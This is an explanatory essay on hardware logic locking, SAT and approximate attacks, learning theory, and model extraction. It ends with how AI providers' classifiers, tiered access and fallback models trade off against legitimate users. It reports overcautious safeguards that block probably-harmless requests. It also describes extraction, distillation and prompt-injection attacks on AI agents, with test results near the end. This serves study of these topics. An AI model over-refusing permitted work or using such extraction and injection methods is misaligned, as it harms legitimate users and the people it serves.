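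With one such block, the expected number of queries is (2ⁿ + m)/2. For 14 input bits and four critical inputs, that is 8,194 queries. The numbers Liu and colleagues measured on the multiplier were close to the formula. When they raised the number of critical inputs from 4 to 32, SFLL became easier to break, but Strong Anti-SAT did not.

Strong Anti-SAT is also subject to the theorem. By its own formulas, a wrong key causes errors on only about two of the 2ⁿ inputs, so the average error is tiny and the expected number of queries is close to the minimum of 1/γ. It changes how much harm each error does, which answers the objection to SARLock that a pirate could choose a key that causes an error only on an input that never occurs.

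The weak point is again the assumption that inputs are picked at random. Every wrong key gives a wrong output on at least one critical input, so querying only the critical inputs would eliminate every wrong key. With four critical inputs, the minimum is 4 queries, not 8,194. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker will know the programs and might try to identify these inputs by watching the multiplier through the scan chain, the chip's test circuitry. They reply that the designer can scramble the scan chain or disable it before sale. But the ordinary SAT attack also needs the scan chain, so reliably closing it off would block that attack whichever lock the chip used.

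Strong Anti-SAT also leaves the original circuit intact beside the lock, so an attacker can remove it as easily as they can remove Anti-SAT. Liu and colleagues' second version, Robust Strong Anti-SAT, uses SFLL's remedy of building wrong outputs for the critical inputs into the circuit itself. It used 0.73% more chip area than SFLL on average.

### CAS-Lock and generalized Anti-SAT

Other designers tried to raise the average itself. *CAS-Lock*, by Shakya, Xu and colleagues, keeps the two-part structure of Anti-SAT but replaces its trees of AND gates with a chain of AND and OR gates. When a chain of AND gates ends in an OR gate, each function outputs 1 on about half of all inputs instead of on a single input, so many wrong keys cause frequent errors. In one 12-bit example, four wrong keys produced wrong outputs on 1,857, 191, 65 and 63 of the 4,096 inputs.

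With eight input bits, the attack always took 255 queries, whatever the mixture of gates, but the same kind of change made Anti-SAT much easier to break. Shakya and colleagues presented this result as contradicting the accepted trade-off.

In their proof, all of the resistance comes from wrong keys that err on exactly one input. Flipping the last bit of one half of any correct key produces such a key. Every input has at least one of these keys that no other input can eliminate, so the attack has to try every input. Keys with many errors raise the average error but don't increase the number of queries, and the single-error keys are as useful to a pirate as a wrong SARLock key.

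In *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking*, Zhou and Zhang (2021) turned this property into a general design rule, with CAS-Lock as a special case. Each input must have at least one wrong key that only that input can eliminate, and all other errors can overlap freely. In their main design, the designer chooses a number t so that about 2⁻ᵗ of the wrong keys cause an error on one input each, and the rest cause errors on about 2⁻ᵗ of all inputs. At t = 1, half the wrong keys cause errors on half the inputs, which gives the highest average error rate, 25%. At t = 8, fewer than 1% of the wrong keys cause only a single error, but the others cause errors on only 0.4% of inputs.

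Zhou and Zhang warn that a high average alone does not show that a lock can withstand approximate attacks. They ran the SAT attack on 25-bit versions and extracted a key after every 50 queries. At t = 3, the key usually had only one error. Higher values of t increased the chance of extracting a key with more errors, but reduced how often such a key erred. At t = 15, such a key was wrong on about 0.003% of inputs. Choosing t therefore brings back a form of the trade-off, between the number of wrong keys with high error rates and how high those rates are.

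Zhou and Zhang compared their design with diversified tree logic, a lock by Shamsi and colleagues that replaces some of the AND gates in Anti-SAT or SARLock with other gates so that every wrong key errs more often. They concede that it resists approximate attacks better than their design, but the SAT attack needs fewer queries to break it. If a wrong key errs on e of the 2ⁿ inputs, the attack needs 2ⁿ/e queries. According to *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes*, even the strongest setting reaches an error rate of only around 2⁻³² with a 64-bit key, where the attack needs around 2³² queries. When no wrong key is nearly harmless, the number of queries is again inversely proportional to the error rate.

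Shakya and colleagues tested their own scheme, CAS-Lock, against AppSAT and got mixed results. AppSAT recovered the correct key for only five of 100 random CAS-Lock blocks with 16 input bits. When they inserted 32 extra key gates to hide each block from removal attacks, AppSAT recovered the correct key for 50 of 100. Anti-SAT with the same extra gates did about as badly, at 51. These counts understate the danger because they include only exact keys, while an approximate attack succeeds with a nearly correct one. Shakya and colleagues recommend testing every block against AppSAT before using it.

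### Decoy keys and key sequences

Nguyen, Flottes and colleagues (2021), in *On Preventing SAT Attack with Decoy Key-Inputs*, proposed SKG-Lock, in which half of the key bits are decoys that play no role in unlocking the chip. The other half, the activation key, controls gates spread through the circuit. A chain of AND gates compares the chip's input with the decoy bits and produces a series of switch signals. Signals from early in the chain turn on for many inputs, and the last one turns on for exactly one input. A gate controlled by the activation key corrupts its wire only when its activation bit is wrong and its switch signal is on.

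Because the corrupted wires lie throughout the circuit, errors are frequent and reach many outputs. On five test circuits with 64 input bits connected to the lock, random wrong keys gave an average error of 33% and affected 87% of the circuits' outputs. For CAS-Lock, the figures were 11% and 6%.

The number of queries again depends on a few nearly harmless keys. If the only wrong activation bit belongs to the gate on the last switch signal, the chip gives a wrong output only for the input that matches the decoy bits. The decoy bits have 2ⁿ settings, and each needs its own query. Nguyen and colleagues note that one gate on the last signal is enough for the proof, however the other gates behave.

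SKG-Lock still did better against AppSAT than a pure point function would. The attack settled on a key for five of six circuits with 32-bit locks, but those keys gave wrong outputs for 0.1% to 4% of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a chip using such a key and running a million operations a second would make thousands of errors each second, which would ruin most products. However, they tested AppSAT with fixed settings, and more random queries would probably eliminate keys with error rates this high. The result shows that SKG-Lock slows an approximate attack, but it doesn't show that SKG-Lock prevents the attack from finding a more accurate key.

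In *TriLock* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the user enters the key as a sequence of inputs during the first clock cycles after a reset. One part of the sequence determines how many queries an attack needs and the other determines the error rate, so the designer can choose the two independently. In a small example with two input wires, where the first part takes two cycles and the second takes one, the attack needs at least 16 queries and the average error can reach 75%.

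To achieve this, the designer picks one value for the second part of the sequence and exempts the keys that end in it from the extra errors. Wrong keys with this ending cause errors only on inputs that begin with the key's own first part, as in SARLock, while other wrong keys can cause errors on every input sequence. In the small example, a quarter of all keys have the exempt ending, and each wrong key among them causes errors on one input sequence in 16. With a longer first part, their error rate becomes negligible. TriLock thus lets a designer set the average error freely, but the proof of its resistance depends on keys that would be useful to a pirate because they cause so few errors.

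### Attacks on the netlist

Several of these locks failed for reasons unrelated to the number of errors. CAS-Lock inherited a flaw from Anti-SAT, in which every key with identical halves is correct. The CAS-Unlock attack exploits this by loading a key of all zeros or all ones. Zhou and Zhang explain that the attack also works on Anti-SAT and on those of their own designs that use two opposite functions. CAS-Lock's designers responded by randomly replacing some XOR gates with XNOR gates, so that identical halves no longer open the lock.

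CAS-Lock was also as easy to remove as Anti-SAT. To prevent this, Shakya and colleagues proposed a mirrored version with two copies of the lock. One copy, merged into the original circuit, has a fixed secret key, and the other takes the key that the user loads. The copies cancel out when the keys match. If an attacker deletes the visible copy, the hidden one still corrupts the circuit.

The original trade-off then returned. The hidden copy corrupts the same inputs for nearly every wrong key, so one query on such an input can eliminate almost all the wrong keys. At the highest error setting, Shakya and colleagues put the chance of picking such an input at about 50%. They tested much lower settings, at which the hidden copy corrupted between 10,000 and 100,000 inputs, or at most about 0.002% of the possible inputs for a 32-bit block. The SAT attack still broke one of the seven circuits, after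 28,182 queries and 13 hours, but ran out of time on the other six.

SFLL has the same defence against removal, but it leaves traces in the netlist. Shakya and colleagues report that the FALL attack, which looks for the logical properties of the comparison circuit, recovered the keys for up to 81% of the combinational test circuits locked with SFLL. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) add in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* that such attacks often need no working chip, and that other attacks on the netlist's structure have undermined CAS-Lock and its variants.

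Saha and colleagues also broke SCONE, a 2025 SFLL-style lock. SCONE adds m extra inputs to a circuit's original n, but each extra input is an XOR of some original inputs, so an attacker still has only 2ⁿ combinations to search, not 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ as its designers argued. With three original inputs and two extra ones, only eight of the 32 combinations of five bits can occur.

In one version of SCONE, the chip contains the circuit that computes the extra inputs. Saha and colleagues recovered the exact formulas for these inputs from the netlist in every case they tried, including a small ARM processor. They propose replacing the XOR formulas with nonlinear ones and report that the modified lock withstood the attacks they tested.

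Zhou, Rezaei and Shen (2019), in *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption*, had already argued that the conflict between query resistance and errors is only part of the problem. They argued that a lock should resist queries, hide its structure and add little hardware. By their account, locks from before the SAT attack hide their structure with little added hardware but can be broken by queries. Later locks resist queries with little added hardware but are vulnerable to structural analysis unless the designer disguises their structure in a provably secure way, and no method for doing so was available. The paper offers a theory and a solution for the conflict between query resistance and errors, but claims only some progress on meeting all three goals at once.

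### A lock that changes every cycle

STREAMLOCK avoids nearly harmless wrong keys by changing its behaviour over time. A circuit called a stream cipher turns a 128-bit key into a long, random-looking series of bits, and the lock combines fresh bits from this series with the chip's outputs on every clock cycle. A wrong key corrupts nearly 50% of the output bits, according to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026).

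The standard SAT attack doesn't apply directly, because the same input gives a different output from one cycle to the next. In principle, a modest number of observed cipher bits is enough to determine a 128-bit key, so the lock depends on the attacker being unable to compute the key from those bits, not on the number of queries needed.

Tambe and colleagues found that the original design offers no protection against someone who can read the netlist. The cipher bits enter at the chip's outputs, so the wire just before each entry point still carries the correct value, and an attacker can connect to it without knowing the key. The team moved the cipher bits to the internal wires where simulated faults disturbed the outputs most. An attacker who doesn't know which wires were chosen would have to search more than 10⁴⁵ combinations on the largest of three test circuits.

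After the move, a solver could still recover the key itself on circuits with many masked wires, because each cycle exposed so many cipher bits. Tambe and colleagues therefore allowed at most seven different cipher bits per cycle, with several wires sharing each bit. The solver then quickly found incorrect keys that fitted the data when it had only a few cycles, and ran out of time when it had more.

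A timeout is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better solver or a longer run might succeed. Tambe and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 10⁴⁵ applies mainly to attackers who can't repeat the fault simulation, and that an attacker who knows the chosen wires can restore the circuit by correcting them in order.

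## Is it harder to copy a function exactly than approximately?

An attacker who holds the locked circuit may need exponentially many queries to copy the function exactly, but never needs that many for a copy that is right on, for example, 99.9% of inputs. Point-function locks rely on this difference. The attacker also has to compute a key that fits the query answers, which can be infeasible even when wrong keys cause many errors.

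### Learning from queries

Computational learning theory studies how much data and computing time a learner needs to reproduce an unknown function. In exact learning, the learner must match the function on every input. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner may be wrong on up to a share ε of inputs, and may exceed that limit with probability up to δ. According to *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes*, Zhou used this theory in 2017 to analyse the conflict between a lock's error rate and its resistance to the SAT attack.

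A passive learner receives random inputs with their correct outputs, while an active learner chooses the inputs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with points on a line, labeled −1 up to some unknown position and +1 after it. Locating that position closely enough to mislabel at most a fraction ε of the points takes roughly 1/ε random examples, but a binary search takes only about log₂(1/ε) queries. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about a thousand examples or ten queries.

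Shamsi and colleagues describe the SAT attack as active learning, because the solver chooses each query. Choosing queries hardly helps against a point function, since no input is much more informative than any other.

For an approximate copy, random queries are enough. The earlier estimate, that about 5,000 of them eliminate every 64-bit key with an error rate of at least 1%, is one case of a general formula. A key that errs on more than a share ε of inputs fits the answers to m random queries with probability below exp(−εm). An l-bit lock has at most 2ˡ such keys, so the chance that any of them fits is below δ once

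m ≥ (l ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a 128-bit key, an error of one in a million and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 93 million queries. A chip that answers a million queries per second needs about a minute and a half. With 99% confidence, any key that fits all the answers then has an error of at most one in a million, whatever the lock. An exact copy of a circuit with n inputs requires an error ε below 1/2ⁿ, so the number of queries given by the formula grows exponentially with n.

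### Exact and approximate secrecy

*On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking* (Shamsi, Pan and Jin, 2019) suggested that locks kept failing partly because the field had no formal definition of security, and proposed several definitions. *In Praise of Exact-Functional-Secrecy in Circuit Locking* (Shamsi and Jin) restates two of them. The attacker has the locked circuit, can make q queries to the oracle and perform t operations, and must produce a circuit that differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

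A lock has approximate functional secrecy if the attacker's chance of success is at most σ higher than that of someone who makes q queries and guesses the other 2ⁿ − q outputs. Exact functional secrecy is the case ε = 0, where the attacker succeeds only by reproducing every output. The designer wants t to be exponentially large and σ exponentially small.

Approximate secrecy is much harder to achieve. Shamsi and Jin give the example of a function that outputs 0 on all but a small share Δ of inputs. The attacker makes a few queries, sees almost only zeros, and submits a circuit that always outputs 0. This copy is wrong on a share Δ of inputs. No lock can prevent this attack, because the attacker never looks at the locked circuit.

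An approximate copy may still be worthless. A password checker that rejects every password is right on all but one input. Shamsi and Jin remark that the most important fact about a point function, the one input that activates it, is hidden. At the other extreme, designers allow some circuits, such as those in neural network accelerators, to make small arithmetic errors. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* reports experiments in which such circuits gave acceptable results even with an incorrect key.

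Keeping the exact function secret, by contrast, is easy. Shamsi and Jin argue that XORing one keyed point function onto a wire can be enough, even against an attacker who finds and deletes it. The attacker can't be sure that the deleted block was part of the lock, because the original design may have contained a comparator that recognises one pattern, with the key supplying that pattern. With an l-bit point function, 2ˡ such designs would all produce the same locked circuit, so the attacker's chance of choosing the right one is about 1 in 2ˡ.

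This argument assumes that the attacker doesn't know which locking method the designer used. An attacker who recognises Anti-SAT will delete it and be left with the correct circuit. Shamsi and Jin reply that real designs contain many comparators and that designers can mix several locks. A pirate has little reason to care whether the copy is exact, since the circuit without the block is wrong on at most one of the block's input patterns.

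### Query hardness and computational hardness

Shamsi and Jin distinguish two ways to hide a key. A point function has query hardness, meaning the attacker needs a very large number of queries but can easily process the answers. A pseudorandom function has what they call algebraic hardness, a form of computational hardness. The answers to a few queries determine the key, but computing the key from them is infeasible.

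A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, and its outputs look like coin flips to anyone who lacks the key and has realistic computing power. On any given input, about half of the possible keys must give 0 and half 1, because a noticeable imbalance would distinguish the function from a random one. As with the early high-error locks, a number of answers proportional to the key length is then enough to determine the key.

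AES-128, a standard cipher that can serve as a pseudorandom function, has a 128-bit key, so a few hundred bits of output are more than enough to identify the key. But Shamsi and Jin put the chance of recovering it at close to zero for any attack that takes fewer than 2¹²⁰ steps.

| | Point function | Pseudorandom function |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that change with a wrong key | almost none | about half |
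| Queries that determine an l-bit key | up to 2ˡ − 1 | proportional to l |
| Finding a key that fits the answers | easy | infeasible |
| Making an approximate copy | easy | infeasible |

The proof about the number of queries has a gap because it assumes that each answer halves the set of keys left by earlier answers, which pseudorandomness doesn't guarantee. If a designer XORs a pseudorandom function with a point function that has its own long key, the result is still pseudorandom, but the added key stays hidden until the attacker happens to query one particular input. The remaining keys produce functions that differ on almost no inputs, so the claim still holds for approximate copies.

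The trade-off between attack resistance and output errors applies only when resistance is measured by the number of queries an attack needs. A lock could corrupt half of all outputs and still defeat the SAT attack if the solver couldn't feasibly compute a key that fits even a few query answers. STREAMLOCK aims for this kind of protection.

Computational hardness has its own drawbacks. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and confidence in it comes from decades of failed attacks. AES gets its strength from repeating a simple scrambling step ten times, which makes the circuit deep. A designer also has to integrate such a function into the chip so that an attacker can't remove it.

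A point function needs many input bits to resist a query attack, because an attacker can make queries quickly. Shamsi and Jin consider a 30-bit point function and a chip that answers a million queries per second. Trying all of the roughly one billion inputs takes less than 20 minutes. The ordinary SAT attack would do much worse, because it adds a copy of the circuit to its formula for each query. At one kilobyte per copy, the formula would take up about a terabyte. Shamsi and Jin designed an attack that finds the rarely active parts of a circuit, handles them by querying alone, and uses the SAT solver for the rest.

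### Circuits that no lock can protect from approximation

In the 2019 paper, Shamsi and colleagues proved that, for large classes of circuits, no lock can make approximate copying exponentially hard when the attacker has an oracle. Their proof extends the example of the function that is almost always 0. If an algorithm can learn every function in a class from queries alone, the attacker can use it to query the working chip and ignore the lock.

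One class that attackers can learn this way is decision trees, which reach an output through a series of tests on the input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that learns a Boolean decision tree with n inputs and m nodes, using a number of queries polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. A chip that computes a small decision tree therefore can't have exponential approximate secrecy, however the designer locks it.

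The result doesn't apply to every circuit. Pseudorandom functions, for example, by definition can't be learned efficiently from queries. The result also rules out only exponential resistance, and a polynomial number of queries can still be large.

Shamsi and colleagues also showed that two weaker goals can be achieved with at most a polynomial increase in circuit size: resistance to exact copying and "best-possible" approximation resistance. The second is meant to ensure that the locked circuit doesn't help an attacker make a better copy than they could with the oracle alone.

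### Repairing the definitions

Chhotaray and Shrimpton blame the failures of published locks on the lack of a formal foundation. *Locked Circuit Indistinguishability* says that after more than a decade of research, researchers still had not agreed on a definition of a secure lock. In *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022) examined the existing definitions and found most either impossible or trivial to satisfy.

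No lock can satisfy the "best-possible" definition, which requires every attacker who has the locked circuit to succeed about as often as every attacker who has only the oracle and the circuit's size. Suppose one attacker always submits the same fixed circuit and another always submits a circuit that outputs 0 on every input. If the original happens to be that fixed circuit, and it isn't close to the all-zero one, the first attacker always succeeds and the second always fails, whatever lock is used.

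By contrast, a definition by Di Crescenzo and colleagues is too weak. It requires only that, for each circuit, some attacker without the locked version does about as well as an attacker who has it. The attacker without the locked version may already know the circuit, so a "lock" that publishes the design unchanged satisfies the definition.

Beerel and colleagues repair both definitions by requiring a single comparison attacker to work for all circuits. Their criticism doesn't affect the impossibility result, which depends on learning algorithms and not on the wording of the "best-possible" definition.

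They also object that a thief may need only part of a design, while under earlier definitions only a copy of the whole counts as a break. Their stronger definition, indistinguishable logic locking, is based on a guessing game. The attacker knows two circuits that share all the information the lock is allowed to reveal, such as their size. The designer locks one of them at random, and the lock is secure if the attacker has at most a ½ + δ chance of guessing which one. Any lock that meets this definition also hides everything about the circuit except what the oracle and the allowed information reveal.

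Universal circuits satisfy the definition perfectly. A universal circuit can perform the function of any circuit with n gates, and the key is a description of the circuit it should imitate. The foundry receives the same hardware for every design of that size, so even with unlimited computing power it can only guess which design is intended. But both the hardware and the key grow in proportion to n log n. For a circuit with about a million gates, the key would have about 21 million bits.

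Beerel and colleagues prove that any lock meeting their definition with a key shorter than this could be used to build a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so shorter keys require assuming that they do. Beerel and colleagues know of no existing lock that relies on such a function, and they suspect that no existing lock meets their definition.

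Even a universal circuit can't hide the information in the working chip's outputs. If the design is a small decision tree, anyone who buys a chip can learn it by querying the chip.

### Copying machine-learning models

A company that sells access to a machine-learning model gives every customer an oracle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction much as PAC learning is defined. The attacker knows what type of model the server runs, sends at most q queries, and succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε. Any active-learning algorithm that can query any input it chooses is therefore an extraction attack.

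For simple models, an exact or nearly exact copy takes few more queries than a rough one. A linear regression model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable answers determine it. Copying a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, to within an error of ε takes about 2d log(1/ε) queries, so each halving of the error adds the same number of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a classifier with 64 inputs to within an error of 0.0001 using 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices.

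Neural networks can be far harder to copy exactly. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate several goals:

- **Accuracy:** the copy gives correct answers on the original's task.
- **Fidelity:** the copy gives the same answers as the original on some set of typical inputs, including its mistakes.
- **Functional equivalence:** the copy gives the same answers as the original on all inputs.
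- **Exact extraction:** the copy has the same internal structure and weights.

For many networks, it is impossible to recover the exact weights from queries alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number often leaves every output unchanged. A locked circuit can similarly have several correct keys.

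Functional equivalence can require exponentially many queries, for the same reason that SARLock does. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks, with two layers of 3k neurons each, that output something other than zero on at most one in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. A copy that always outputs zero would therefore be correct on almost every input. With 8-bit image pixels, p is 256, and 24 neurons per layer are enough to force about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries for an exact copy, as many as a 64-bit SARLock.

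A thief also can't easily verify an exact copy. The SAT attack ends with a proof that the key is correct, but Jagielski and colleagues show that checking whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) therefore uses a slightly weaker standard, which requires the copy's outputs to be very close to the original's on almost all inputs. Some of its copies of small networks matched the originals to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but about a billionth of inputs.

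Approximate copying can be hard too. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, the number of examples needed for a faithful copy grows exponentially with depth. The proof covers methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, including the usual training methods. In this respect, these networks are more like pseudorandom functions than point functions. But trained networks don't have random weights and may be much easier to copy.

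### Defences that change answers or watch queries

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that a provider can't stop a thief from copying a yes-or-no classifier by making each answer wrong with a probability ρ below one half. Random errors average out, and the number of queries grows by a factor of at most 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × ln(q/δ), where q is the number needed without the errors. In their test with 40% of answers wrong, copying the 64-input classifier took 36,546 queries and would have cost $3.65. Ordinary customers would have received the same share of wrong answers.

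The proof doesn't cover defences that choose which answers to change and answer some queries wrongly at least half the time. One such defence stopped the best active-learning attacks, but a passive learner still copied the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that preventing extraction might require making the model less accurate.

Randomness has a similar effect on circuits. *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Ahmed and Shamsi, 2026) studies locked circuits whose outputs depend partly on hidden random bits. An answer from the oracle may then make a key less likely without ruling it out, so the attacker may never be able to prove that a key is correct. If every output flips with probability one half, the oracle reveals nothing, but it is also useless to its owner.

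A provider can also leave the answers unchanged and look for suspicious queries. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer calls such a defence complete if harmless customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches and stops anyone trying to copy the model. A complete and sound defence makes a model provably secure if that type of model is hard to learn from ordinary queries.

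For models as simple as small decision trees, however, Karchmer proves that no efficient defence can be both sound and complete, even in a basic sense. A thief can learn the model with queries that the defence can't distinguish from ordinary ones. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, the task is to find which bits of the input are added together, given answers about whether their sum is odd or even, some of which are wrong. This hardness helps the thief because it disguises the queries.

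This result is the closest theoretical counterpart to the trade-off in logic locking, because a provider who wants to stop every thief has to restrict some harmless customers. It applies to efficient defences that only observe queries, and the proof covers decision trees, not large neural networks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives a related limit on how well a provider can detect attacks without also flagging harmless users, but it covers attacks that search for inputs a model misclassifies, not copying.

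### What applies to large language models

The point-function argument extends easily to language models. A model could behave unusually on one rare prompt, and no realistic number of queries would be sure to find it. The argument behind the impossibility result also extends to them, because no safeguard can hide what can be learned from the answers it allows.

Other results depend on assumptions that language models don't meet. In the SAT attack, the attacker has the full netlist and lacks only the key, but someone copying a commercial language model usually has neither its weights nor its exact design. The PAC formula assumes a known, finite set of candidates. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters and yes-or-no answers, it would give an upper bound of about a trillion queries to reach an error of 1%, which is too loose to be useful.

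An error rate measured over all possible inputs also means little for text, because almost every possible string of words is nonsense. The results on random wrong labels assume that each question has one correct label, but language models usually draw their answers at random from many acceptable ones.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) starts instead from a pattern that researchers have measured in real language models. Before choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each combination of a continuation and a possible next token. If the table has rank d, every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows, so the model's behaviour on d well-chosen prompts determines its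 behaviour on all the others.

Tables from real models have approximately low rank. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the approximation is good enough, an algorithm with access to the logits can produce a close copy in polynomial time. This resembles the impossibility result for circuits in that approximate copying would be efficient.

Real models don't yet meet the proof's condition that the approximation error fall as a large power of 1/d, where d is the rank. On OLMo2-1b, a small open model, the error fell only as 1/d^0.1, so halving it requires a rank about a thousand times higher. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a very small story-writing model, produced readable but odd text, including a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, a central component of language models, but describes its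 setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications.

Access to logits matters a great deal in this theory. Without it, the learner sees only sampled text, and Golowich and colleagues note that even models of rank 2 can then be infeasible to learn, because they can encode the problem of learning parity with noise. This is a worst-case result and is weak evidence about ordinary models. Distillation, a popular way to build language models, trains one model on the outputs of another. A company that uses it to copy a competitor's abilities needs accuracy on useful tasks but doesn't need to reproduce the competitor's mistakes, so proofs that a faithful copy is hard to make don't show that those abilities are safe from copying.

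## Who bears the errors when the protected system is an AI model?

On a locked chip, only someone who loads a wrong key gets wrong outputs. Most AI services have no such key, so a safeguard that refuses a request or weakens an answer does so for every user who sends that request. Some companies now give vetted customers a less restricted version of the same model. Approval then works somewhat like a key, but legitimate users without it still get refusals and weakened answers.

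### Four kinds of extraction

An attacker may query a language model to copy its abilities through distillation, which uses a large number of answers, so no single answer matters much. The reasoning that a model produces before its final answer is also valuable for distillation because it contains the intermediate steps. Some providers withhold this reasoning or show only a summary.

Other attackers want dangerous information, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. One detailed answer can be enough, and the people it harms are mostly outsiders. A model can also leak training data in a single answer by repeating a memorised passage, which may contain private details about someone who has never used the model.

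These differences determine how many mistakes a safeguard can make and still work. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. But spoiling one answer in a thousand would hardly affect someone training a copy of the model.

A provider may guard against several kinds of extraction at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic expected the filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

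### A chip and a model compared

| | Locked chip | Deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | The key | The weights, and whatever else the provider withholds: hidden reasoning, dangerous information, training data |
| What the attacker holds | The locked netlist and a working chip | Usually just an account |
| What counts as success | A circuit that is right on all inputs, or nearly all | A useful copy, the hidden reasoning, one dangerous answer or one memorised passage |
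| Who receives wrong outputs | Anyone with a wrong key | Anyone whose request triggers the safeguard |
| Whether the failure is visible | Rarely, if errors are rare | Yes for a refusal, not always for a weaker or altered answer |

The main difference is in the fourth row. Beerel and colleagues call a locking scheme correct only if L(K, X) = C(X) for every circuit C, every input X, and every locked circuit L and key K that the scheme produces from C. By definition, then, a licensed user gets no wrong outputs. The only drawbacks for that user are that the added gates take up chip area, slow signals down and use power.

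In the earlier grid of wrong keys and inputs, a designer can add any number of marks without harming customers, because the correct key has no marks. An AI service without a key has only one row, so marking a prompt causes errors for everyone who sends it, including students and researchers as well as thieves. Customer logins don't separate honest queries from hostile ones, since a thief can open an account too.

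A low error rate (low corruptibility) on a locked chip therefore benefits the pirate and makes no difference to the licensed user, while on an AI service without a key it benefits both honest users and attackers. To put more of the errors on attackers, the provider has to find requests that attackers send more often than honest users do.

Many requests don't reveal who is asking. Someone who wants to find a flaw in a program may intend to repair it or to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and sets them to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" lets fewer harmful requests through. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users.

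### Tiered access

A provider can add a second row to the grid by treating some customers differently. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, so the same request can get different answers depending on who sends it.

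A Fable user whose request triggers the safeguards usually gets an answer from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic reported that the first Fable model scored broadly the same as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger and similarly to Opus 4.8 where they did.

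If the classifiers were perfect, the two versions would score the same on tasks unrelated to the restricted subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports a gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an AI agent carries out through a command line. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference equivalent to three or four tasks. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so chance could account for some of the difference.

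Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened", according to a company footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). The tasks concentrate on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and the speed of graphics processors, and paddo points out that cybersecurity is not among them. On two other tests, of computer use and business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened.

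For version 5.2, Anthropic reports a much smaller gap on a different test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The difference is about half a task, far too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards became more precise, because the two tests contain different tasks. Neither gap measures how well the safeguards withhold dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's comparison table gives cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

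Many users can also notice an interruption even when the average rate is low. Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on rebuilding programs from only the compiled version and its documentation. A weaker model took over for less than 1% of all steps, but 72% of the runs included at least one such step. Similarly, the share of affected inputs in the locked processor was a poor guide to the effect on whole programs.

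Users may not know why an answer is worse. Anthropic says it notifies them when it blocks a Fable 5 request and sends it to Opus 4.8. But paddo recalls that in July many users believed the model itself had become less capable. An outside benchmarking group then showed that the weights had not changed and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A weaker model may also be easier to attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic tested such attacks with the safeguards switched on, and paddo reports the results. In a coding test with a strong attacker, the safeguards diverted 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks were on the fallback's answers, and none were on the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. In a computer-use test, 21 of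 the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model.

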